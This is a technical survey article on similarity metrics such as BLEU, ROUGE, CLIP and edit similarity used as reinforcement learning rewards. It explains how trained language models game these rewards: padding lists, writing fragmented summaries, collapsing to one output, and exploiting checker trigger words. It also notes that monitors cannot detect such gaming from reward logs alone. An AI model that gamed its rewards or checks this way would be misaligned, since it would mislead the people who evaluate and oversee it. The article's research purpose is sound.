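# Similarity metrics as reward signals and how models game them

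## What a similarity reward is and how training exploits it

A similarity reward is a number that a program computes from how close a model's output is to a reference, such as a human translation, a graph of clinical findings, a target picture or a sentence describing a goal. Developers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Similarity rewards are attractive mostly because they are cheap. Once the reference exists, the program can score any number of outputs without a person reading them. But every similarity measure misses some differences between outputs, and training can exploit the differences it misses.

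*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a simple case in which researchers trained a model to judge other models' answers by writing critiques. They rewarded it for recall, meaning how much of a human's critique reappeared in the model's. The model learned to write too many critiques, because each extra one raised the chance of matching the human's points and the reward didn't penalize the surplus. The training reward rose while performance on benchmarks fell.

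The human critique in that case is the reference. The model in training is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs or actions. The reward is the number the policy receives for one output. It may be the raw similarity score or a value derived from it. For agents that act in many steps, it sometimes includes the change in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. The target is what the designer wants, in this case a model that judges answers well, and it is not part of the reward computation. Gaming is raising the reward without getting closer to the target.

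Most papers call this reward hacking. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, avoid that term because it also covers tampering, where a system changes the reward itself, which a model that writes too many critiques does not do. Researchers also disagree about how bad the outcome must be before the term applies. According to Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this definition makes every proxy hackable except a rescaled copy of the true reward. They reserve the term for cases where the proxy initially correlated with the true reward and the policy ends up worse than a base policy, such as the model before training. Their threshold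 helps in deciding whether to discard a trained model, but the broader sense is more useful for judging a metric, because a score that rises while quality stays the same is already misleading.

### One step of training

A training step starts with a prompt, for which the policy samples several outputs. A program scores each one against the reference. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the better-scoring outputs become more probable and the worse ones less. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, "better" means better than the other outputs for the same prompt. If the G outputs in a group earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, output i has the advantage

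$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and the algorithm applies that advantage to every token of the output. A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose four translations of one sentence score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a gap of 0.01, which may mean nothing to a reader, affect the policy as much as a gap of 0.2. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares with the original, skips this division and uses only the score minus the mean. In both versions, the policy moves towards the best translation in the group even if all four are bad. The full GRPO objective also contains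 a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed starting model.

Two older methods use the same ingredients differently. Minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation, turns the similarity score into a loss Δ, for instance the negative of BLEU, a measure of word overlap. It then minimizes the expected loss over a sample S of candidate translations:

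$$\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{P(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y')^{\alpha}}$$

P(y) is the policy's probability for candidate y, y* is the reference, and α controls how sharply Q concentrates on the likelier candidates. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected loss of −0.50, and shifting to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83. Because Q sums to one over the sample, one candidate's share can rise only if the others' combined share falls. GRPO gets a similar effect by subtracting the group's mean, but it counts each sampled output equally, whereas minimum risk training weights each candidate by its probability.

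Self-critical sequence training uses only one comparison. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) sampled one caption from the policy and generated another greedily, by picking the most probable word at each position. The advantage is the sampled caption's score minus the greedy caption's score, so a sample becomes more probable only if it outscores what the model would currently produce in use. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, mentions its use with CIDEr, a caption metric, and ROUGE, a summary metric.

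None of these methods needs to differentiate the metric, so they work with any program that returns a number. For the same reason, that number is the only information about an output that the update gets from the metric.

### Outputs the metric does not separate

Moya and colleagues formalize the central difficulty for a checker that either accepts or rejects each output. If the policy produces correct accepted outputs with probability $p_G$ and wrongly accepted ones with probability $p_H$, its expected reward is $p_G + p_H$. A policy that swaps every correct output for a wrongly accepted one therefore earns the same expected reward. A graded similarity score sorts outputs into many levels instead of two, but the same reasoning holds within each level. Two outputs with the same score earn the same reward however different they are, so training can shift the policy from one to the other. If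 the worse output scores even slightly higher, GRPO pushes the policy toward it.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) studied models that describe emotions in their own words. Its metric ignored synonyms, so repeating an emotion in different words did not lower the score, and each additional emotion word was another chance to match the reference. The trained model tended to produce long outputs full of emotion words. These outputs took longer to generate and were harder to read.

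Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms, beyond a policy's freedom to move, that explain why it moves the wrong way. First, wrongly accepted outputs contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted outputs, so a bad habit tends to reinforce itself once it is common. Second, the adjustment that makes correct outputs likelier than rejected ones may also make wrongly accepted outputs likelier than correct ones, an effect they call leakage. For example, a summarizer learning to include the reference's words could, through the same adjustment, learn to list them. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it limits gaming.

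Their analysis assumes idealized, continuous training and a fixed checker that never rejects a correct output, so it does not predict how fast a real run will go wrong. Under those assumptions, they prove that the record of prompts, outputs and rewards would look the same if every accepted output were correct. A monitor therefore cannot detect the gaming from that record alone and needs separate information about correctness.

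### False positives and false negatives

A metric can reward outputs that do not meet the goal, or fail to reward outputs that do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines both errors for a pass-or-fail reward. The false positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that a bad output passes, and the false negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that a good output fails. A graded score has no pass mark, so the corresponding errors are bad outputs that score like good ones, and the reverse.

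False negatives arise largely because the reference contains only one of many acceptable translations or sets of corrections, and the metric marks down the others. BLEU may under-reward valid paraphrases, as *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) notes, and a translation that people prefer can score below a more literal one. Standard metrics for grammar correction penalize any correction missing from the reference, which assumes that the reference contains every good correction. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) raises the same objection for image generation and other design tasks, where scoring criteria drawn from one valid solution penalize equally valid alternatives.

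Even in mathematics, a rule-based checker can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference, such as "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that these checkers rejected 14% of correct responses on average, and that the rejections became more frequent as the models writing the answers became stronger.

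A good output that the metric refuses tends to fall below its group's average, so training makes it rarer and the policy narrows towards the reference's own phrasing. That is a loss, but usually a bounded one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors of either kind mostly slow learning. With advantages that only subtract the group mean, such errors scale the useful signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

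so a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% leave 70% of it.

False positives can ruin training if the policy learns to produce them at will. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A metric's average error rate therefore matters less than whether the policy can reach some kind of output that reliably triggers the error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also links reward hacking more directly to false positives than to false negatives. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which rewarded agents for following instructions, false positives harmed learning more than false negatives did.

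Fixing a checker that rejects correct answers can make it easier to game. Huang and colleagues used language models to recheck answers that the rules had rejected, which raised the share of correct answers accepted on one dataset from 84% to 92%. Some of these more lenient checkers improved training, but others were easy to game.

### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Researchers usually choose a metric by how well its scores agree with human ratings on a sample of outputs. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do much the same job, since both measure the quality of generated content, and that the two research fields should borrow more from each other. But a metric used as a reward has to do more than rank the outputs of existing systems, because training on its scores changes which outputs it has to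 rank next.

The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues shows exactly where the guarantee runs out. They call a proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ correlated with the true reward R if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{m}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

where $\tilde{m}$ and m are the two rewards' means and $\tilde{\sigma}$ and σ their standard deviations, all under the base policy. The average runs only over behaviour that the base policy produces. An output it never produces contributes nothing to r, so the metric can be wildly wrong about that output and r stays as high as before. Training then searches for whatever scores well, including outputs of that kind. In one of their examples, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, and the correlation breaks down when a controller optimizes speed directly.

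Pang and colleagues ran a small demonstration with Sudoku. They trained a classifier to recognize valid grids from a million examples, including 500 invalid grids that ended in 7 and were mislabeled as valid. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out grids. They then trained a generator to complete partly filled grids, using the classifier's output as the reward. Soon about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, and more than 80% were invalid. Only 0.1% of correct completions end in 7, so a test on ordinary grids would rarely expose the flaw. The reward was a learned classifier and involved no reference, but the argument does not depend on that.

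Metrics in everyday use have similar gaps. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MetricX, a learned translation metric, had the highest consistency with human ratings in a 2024 comparison. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best, and it gave −2.36 to a Korean sentence when the task called for Chinese. It was comparing the output with the source sentence, not with a reference. Presumably few of the rated translations had been in the wrong language. The paper found that training on such scores amplifies the gaps, and that a model may end up simply repeating the source sentence.

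BLEURT, another learned metric, agrees with human raters better than BLEU does. Yet in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that an English–German translator trained on BLEURT gave nearly the same output, a remark about a hotel, for hundreds of unrelated sentences, while training on BLEU caused no such collapse. Huang and colleagues saw a similar reversal, in which some checkers trained specially for accuracy were easier to game than off-the-shelf models. Agreement with human raters is still a reason to try a metric, but checking whether the metric stays reliable under optimization requires testing it on outputs chosen because they score well.

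### The main families of metric

Similarity metrics miss different things depending on what they compare. Word-overlap metrics count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. One such metric, ROUGE-N, in its recall form, is the share of the reference's n-grams that reappear in the output (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). BERTScore instead compares embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns so that related items lie close together. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. BERTScore tracks human judgement better than ROUGE, but both kinds of metric correlate poorly with human preferences on long texts, according to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025).

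CLIP, a model that embeds images and sentences in one space, extends the same idea to pictures. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a failure typical of image rewards, in which the score keeps rising late in training while artifacts appear and colours become oversaturated. A reward for matching a target image can also miss how the image came about. *EgoForge* (2026), a paper on generating first-person video, tested a clip that only repeated a still of the finished task. The clip scored 0.82 on visual alignment with the goal although nobody in it did anything, and only the other reward terms kept its total low.

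| Family | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU, ROUGE, edit similarity) | Words, n-grams or characters shared with the reference text | Paraphrase, and whether the matching words add up to a readable or true statement |
| Text embeddings and learned metrics (BERTScore, BLEURT) | Vectors for the two texts, or a trained network's estimate of how well they agree | Often small changes that reverse the meaning, and odd outputs unlike the metric's training data |
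| Graph overlap | Entities and relations extracted from the output and from the reference | Whatever the extraction drops, such as phrasing and surrounding text |
| Image–text match (CLIP) | The embedding of an image and the embedding of a sentence | Much fine detail, and flaws that the sentence does not mention |
| Image–image match | Pixels or embeddings of the output and of a target image | How the image came about, such as the code behind it or the actions leading up to it |

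## Rewarding word overlap: BLEU, ROUGE and edit similarity

Word-overlap metrics are the oldest similarity rewards for text, and their formulas are short enough to check by hand. BLEU dates from 2002 and serves mainly to score machine translations. It measures how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference. For each length n, the clipped precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\left(\text{count}_{\text{out}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\right)}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{out}}(g)}$$

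where g runs over the distinct n-grams of the output. If there are several references, $\text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)$ is the highest count in any one of them. BLEU then combines the precisions, usually for n from 1 to 4 with equal weights $w_n$, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

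Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length to the output if there are several.

Each part of the formula blocks a different kind of gaming. Clipping stops the policy from gaining by repeating a matching word, because a word that occurs once in the reference earns credit only once. Dividing by the output's own count lowers the score for surplus words. The longer n-grams penalize outputs that contain the right words in the wrong order. The brevity penalty stops the policy from writing only the two or three words most likely to match. The exponential of averaged logarithms is a geometric mean, so a single $p_n$ of zero makes the whole score zero, and implementations usually smooth the counts to avoid this.

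ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, starts from the number m of matching words and computes precision P, recall R and their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For ROUGE-1, m is the clipped number of shared words. For ROUGE-L, m is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall alone doesn't penalize extra words, and precision alone favours very short outputs. F1 penalizes both extra words and very short outputs, and ROUGE-L also accounts for word order.

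The table gives the scores of seven outputs against the reference "the patient has no fever". BLEU uses n-grams only up to n = 2 because the texts are so short.

| Output | Unigram recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU (n ≤ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the the the the the | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| the patient | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| fever no has patient the | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
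| the patient has no fever cough pain rash nausea chills | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| the patient has fever | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| the patient is without fever | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| temperature is normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four outputs use tricks that the metrics were designed to catch, and at least one metric penalizes each of them or gives it a low score. The last three are ordinary sentences, and ROUGE-1 scores the false one highest. "The patient has fever" drops one word from the reference, which reverses the meaning, but it gets 0.89. A correct paraphrase gets 0.60, and a correct statement in different words gets 0. If GRPO sampled these three as one group and used ROUGE-1 as the reward, their advantages would be about 1.06, 0.28 and −1.34, so the update would favour the false sentence most. This is a serious defect when BLEU or ROUGE is used to reward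 radiology reports, because they consist largely of statements that something is absent.

### Early results in translation and summarization

In the mid-2010s, neural text models learned by predicting each word of a human text from the words before it. When generating text, they had to continue from their own words, so early mistakes accumulated. The training also did not optimize BLEU or ROUGE, the metrics researchers used to compare the models. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) addressed both problems in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* by using the metric as a reward.

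Plain reinforcement learning from a random start never converged in a reasonable time. An untrained model choosing from some 10,000 words at every step has little chance of producing anything the metric rewards. MIXER therefore begins with ordinary next-word training on the references. It then uses reinforcement learning for the last two or three words of each sequence, with the score of the complete output as the reward, and keeps next-word training for the rest. After more epochs it extends reinforcement learning to another two or three words, and so on until it covers the whole sequence.

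MIXER raised ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, from 13.01 to 16.22 on news headlines. It raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. In each case, the score that rose was the one that training had optimized. Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headline models on a metric that training had not optimized. The model trained on ROUGE-2 got a BLEU of 5.80, well below the 8.16 of the model trained only to predict the next word. The model trained on BLEU improved on both metrics, with a BLEU of 9.32 and a ROUGE-2 of 15.1. The formulas probably explain the difference, because their ROUGE-2 measured only recall, which doesn't penalize extra words, while BLEU does.

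*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three ways of training a model to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles: next-word prediction, self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a mixture of both. Five human raters, who didn't know which model had written which summary, scored each model's summaries of 100 test articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

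| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries, and raters also found them less relevant. Their most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a Formula One report ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the next-word model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. The fragments raise the reward because ROUGE-L counts every word that extends the common subsequence, even if the sentence around it is incomplete. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

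The mixture, which repaired the readability, minimizes

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss from the ROUGE reward and $L_{\text{ML}}$ is the next-word loss on human summaries. They set γ to 0.9984. That looks like almost pure reinforcement learning, but γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses. The next-word term keeps the policy assigning high probability to text that people wrote, and strings of fragments are rare in such text. The price was about 1.3 points of ROUGE-1, which in view of the ratings was no loss.

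Other researchers took the warning seriously. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the pure ROUGE model's scores out of its comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept ROUGE but introduced two new rewards. One gave more weight to important words, and the other favoured summaries that follow logically from the reference. Together they beat the plain ROUGE reward on all four automatic metrics in the paper's comparison. The human evaluation compared the final model only with an earlier system, so it does not show how much the new rewards improved readability over ROUGE alone.

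### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Results like these, together with unstable training, discouraged most researchers from using word-overlap rewards for general language models. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea with much stronger models to see whether BLEU could replace a reward model. Reward models are networks trained on human preferences to score answers, and they are expensive to build.

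The researchers first tested whether BLEU agrees with human preferences. They used records from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers to their request and pick the better one. They sampled 900 comparisons with a clear winner and had language models write reference answers to the same prompts. After they removed prompts that at least one of these models had refused, 889 comparisons remained. They then scored both original answers by BLEU against the references and counted how often the user's preferred answer scored higher.

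| Scoring method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model: 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section. The table uses the results section's figure, which puts BLEU with five references 3.4 points behind, a larger gap than with the introduction's figure.

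BLEU's usefulness depended heavily on which model wrote the references. With references from a very small model, BLEU was less useful than measuring length. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Agreement tended to fall as this length mismatch grew, with a correlation of −0.78 across reference models. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts obscure the informative ones.

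More references also helped, but some of the improvement may come from which models were added, because the sets grew in a fixed order, beginning with Gemini and DeepSeek and adding Claude fourth. N-gram precision and the brevity penalty each agreed with users less well alone than when combined in BLEU. In a larger sample of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look different.

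The researchers assembled 50,000 prompts with existing reference answers. People had written 45.2% of the answers, and language models had written most of the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model scored the lowest BLEU, then trained it with GRPO for one pass through them. At each of the 1,250 steps, the model sampled eight answers of up to 512 tokens to each of four prompts. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with the smaller reward model, GRPO with random rewards, and supervised training on the reference answers.

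The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Llama first needed supervised training on the full 50,000 examples because it could hardly handle chat prompts. A language model graded the results on four instruction-following benchmarks, with these averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, the first supervised round) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
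| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one epoch | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| The developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The models clearly learned something from BLEU that they did not learn from random rewards, and BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the three models. Its advantage over supervised training is more doubtful. The paper's main comparison gives both methods one epoch, but an epoch of GRPO contains eight times as many steps. When supervised training ran for the same 1,250 steps, it overtook BLEU on both Qwen models, by 1.2 and 3.9 points. Chang and colleagues report this in an appendix and point out that no comparison between such different procedures is strictly fair. Still, someone who already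 has good reference answers should try plain supervised training before building a BLEU reward. The case for BLEU over a reward model is stronger, because BLEU needs no preference data and its fastest implementation scores an answer about 48 times as quickly.

The researchers also checked for gaming. Two co-authors who had not set up the task or seen any outputs compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which was which. In each pair, one answer came from the 7B model trained on BLEU and the other from the 7B model trained on the reward model. The first annotator judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the second in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, and the second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. Where both expressed a preference, their agreement was fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34. The comparison is enough to rule out the sort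 of collapse that Paulus and colleagues saw, which any reader would have noticed, but it is too small and noisy to establish that the two rewards are equally good.

The model trained on BLEU did slightly better on an automatic check of factual claims against web search results. On long factual answers it scored 89.0, against 87.0 for the model trained with a reward model and 81.6 for the one given one epoch of supervised training. On history questions the scores were 54.2, 50.5 and 51.4, respectively. On short questions about current facts, the BLEU and reward-model versions were level. The check measures how many claims the search results support, so an answer can score well without answering the question.

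The BLEU-trained 7B model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the BLEU-trained 3B model began 51.6% that way, although almost none of the references open with the word. The models trained on the reward model similarly came to open with "Sure!". BLEU therefore probably did not cause the pattern by rewarding the word, and the researchers think that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen.

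### Why training on BLEU did not collapse

Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, high-quality references and better training algorithms. This is plausible, though they did not test each cause separately. Paulus and colleagues trained a small network that had seen only one kind of news summary, and optimizing it for ROUGE could easily make its English less fluent. Qwen2.5-7B already writes fluently before reinforcement learning, so most of the answers it samples are readable. GRPO therefore mainly reinforces some readable answers over others, and BLEU is a reasonable guide to which are better.

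A smaller experiment with the 1,000 hardest prompts tested the effect of the references directly. The 7B model averaged 45.3 with the original references, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's. The untrained model averaged 34.3, and the Gemini-trained model scored clearly below it on two of the four benchmarks. Yet Gemini's references had reached 69.5% agreement with users, only about three points behind Claude's, so this failure would have been hard to predict from agreement alone. The brevity penalty is a likely cause. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512. Even its longest answers were shorter than a typical reference, so the reward favoured length whatever the content.

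The choice of prompts also mattered. Training on 1,000 prompts on which the untrained model already scored well gave an average of 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's average. Training on 1,000 random prompts gave 40.7. A developer who skips prompt selection should expect lower scores than the headline results.

The short training run is the third plausible reason, and it leaves the largest gap in the evidence. The policy trained on each of the 5,000 prompts only once. Gaming often appears only after the easy improvements are used up, and Chang and colleagues say that they did not fully explore longer training, larger models or more data. When they increased the number of hard prompts from 1,000 to 5,000, the reward-model version's score rose from 44.1 to 45.9, while the BLEU version's fell from 45.3 to 44.6. These differences may be noise, but they hint slightly at a ceiling and give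 no reason to expect that more training on BLEU would keep helping.

### Lists that grow when extra items are free

BLEU resists padding because every extra word lowers its precision. Rewards without such a charge invite the policy to list as many items as it can, as the emotion model described earlier did with emotion words. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025), an earlier version of that work, already reported the habit. The remedy in both versions was to multiply the similarity score by a length penalty. If the output lists o emotion words and the reference lists y, the penalty is 1 as long as o ≤ y. Beyond that, the researchers tried three formulas:

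$$P_1 = \frac{1}{o - y + 1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{y}{o}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log y}{\log o}$$

If the reference has three words and the output has six, the policy keeps 25% of its score under P₁, 50% under P₂ and 61% under P₃. The researchers describe P₃ as the mildest of the three, and it usually is. But when the reference is a single word, log y is zero, so the formula as printed removes the entire reward if the output has even one extra word.

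All three penalties stopped the overlong outputs. *AffectGPT-RL* reports a score of 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with P₃, 67.79 with P₂ and 67.60 with P₁. Part of this drop of less than a point may not reflect worse performance, since the unpenalized model was scored on the same metric it exploited with surplus words. With P₁, the strictest penalty, the reward itself deteriorated during training. P₂ and P₃ did not have this effect, and their average scores over three repeated runs were practically equal, so either is a sensible first choice. Training still had a side effect on simpler tasks. When asked only whether a clip was positive or negative, the trained model tended to offer fine-grained emotion words, and its scores on sentiment benchmarks fell slightly.

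A length penalty needs a formula for how much extra text to allow. F1 avoids that choice because its precision term already penalizes surplus content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* switched to F1 after its model wrote too many critiques when rewarded for recall. The paper had compared several ways of scoring a critique on 49 hand-labelled examples. Recall, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, was the most accurate at 93.9%. F1 restricted to the core points of each critique reached 91.8% with the same model, a difference of one example. The test was far too small to justify preferring recall, which failed in training despite scoring highest.

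The final version used a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, to extract the core points and compute F1. The model being trained received a bonus only if F1 exceeded 0.5 and it had picked the better of the two answers it was judging. With this reward, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 0.648, compared with 0.616 without the critique bonus. When wrong verdicts could also earn the bonus, accuracy was 0.628, and the reward stagnated or declined late in training.

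*EnGRICH* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, uses a stricter F1 to evaluate critiques. A language model turns the human critique into a checklist of h points and splits the model's critique into a claims. It then matches claims to points one to one, and with a total match of M the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

One-to-one matching limits credit for repeated claims, as clipping does for repeated words in BLEU, because a point made twice can match only once. Suppose the checklist has four points and a critique makes three claims, each matching a different point. Its F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. Adding six claims that match nothing lowers F1 to 6/13, or 0.46, while recall stays at 0.75.

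The same arithmetic shows a weakness in giving a fixed bonus for any F1 above 0.5. A critique with those three matching claims keeps its F1 above 0.5 until it contains eight claims, so the policy could add up to four useless ones without losing the bonus. Both methods also rely on a language model to decide what counts as a claim and a match, and a policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

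### Edit similarity for code

Program code is an unpromising place for word overlap, since one wrong character can break a program and two correct programs may have little text in common. Running tests is the obvious alternative, but real projects are costly to run and often lack a ready environment in which to do so. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, therefore rewarded similarity to the patch that a project had actually accepted. The reward is −1 if the output has the wrong format. Otherwise it is the score that Python's standard text-comparison tool, SequenceMatcher, gives to the predicted patch and the accepted one:

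$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

T is the total number of characters in both texts. To find M, the tool takes the longest block of characters that the texts share, repeats the search to the left and right of that block, and adds up the lengths of all the blocks. The formula is again an F1, but it counts characters in matching blocks instead of matching words. An exact copy scores 1, and both padding and omissions lower the score.

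It also has the same blind spot as in the fever example. Suppose the accepted fix is the Python line `return a[-1]`, which returns the last item of a list. The line `return a[len(a)-1]` does the same thing and scores 0.80. The line `return a[1]` returns the second item, which is usually wrong, and scores 0.96. A fix that takes another approach may share little text with the accepted patch and score low even if it passes every test. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the policy from exploring such equivalent solutions. They did not measure how often working patches received low scores.

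The reward was still useful. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO for 1,600 steps on bug reports and accepted fixes from public GitHub projects, excluding the projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified, which they used as the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues on which a patch counts only if it passes the project's tests, so the score does not depend on textual similarity.

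Given the right files and one attempt per issue, the reinforcement-trained model fixed 34.8% of issues, compared with 29.6% for a version with supervised training on similar data and 5.4% for the original model. The original model scored low largely because it seldom produced a correctly formatted edit. The supervised version is a fairer comparison because its formatting was slightly better than the reinforcement-trained model's, so the 5-point gain over it must come from better repairs. With 500 candidate patches per issue and tests to choose among them, the reinforcement-trained model reached 41.0%, the best result as of February 2025 for a model with under 100 billion parameters.

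Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the accepted patch and 0 for anything else. This rule never rewards a near miss like `return a[1]`, but the model rarely earned any reward under it. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and the model repaired fewer issues than the one trained on graded similarity. Graded similarity gave partial credit, so the model could learn long before it could reproduce a whole patch.

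The most visible shortcut in the project came from the data. In early experiments, the prompt contained only the files that the accepted patch had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it received. To correct this, the researchers added relevant files that needed no change. They planned next to let the model run code during training, which would give it evidence of whether a patch works that comparing texts cannot provide.

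## Rewarding closeness in meaning: embeddings and learned text metrics

In the earlier example, every word-overlap metric scored "temperature is normal" 0 against the reference "the patient has no fever". Researchers developed semantic metrics to credit such paraphrases. These metrics use a neural network to estimate how close two texts are in meaning, so a policy can earn a reward without copying the reference's words. But the policy can also exploit the network's mistakes, which are harder to foresee than those of a formula people can check by hand.

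### How the metrics compare two texts

The simplest design gives each whole text one embedding. An encoder splits the text into tokens, computes a vector for each token in the light of its neighbours, and combines these vectors into one, often by averaging. If u is the output's vector and v is the reference's, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

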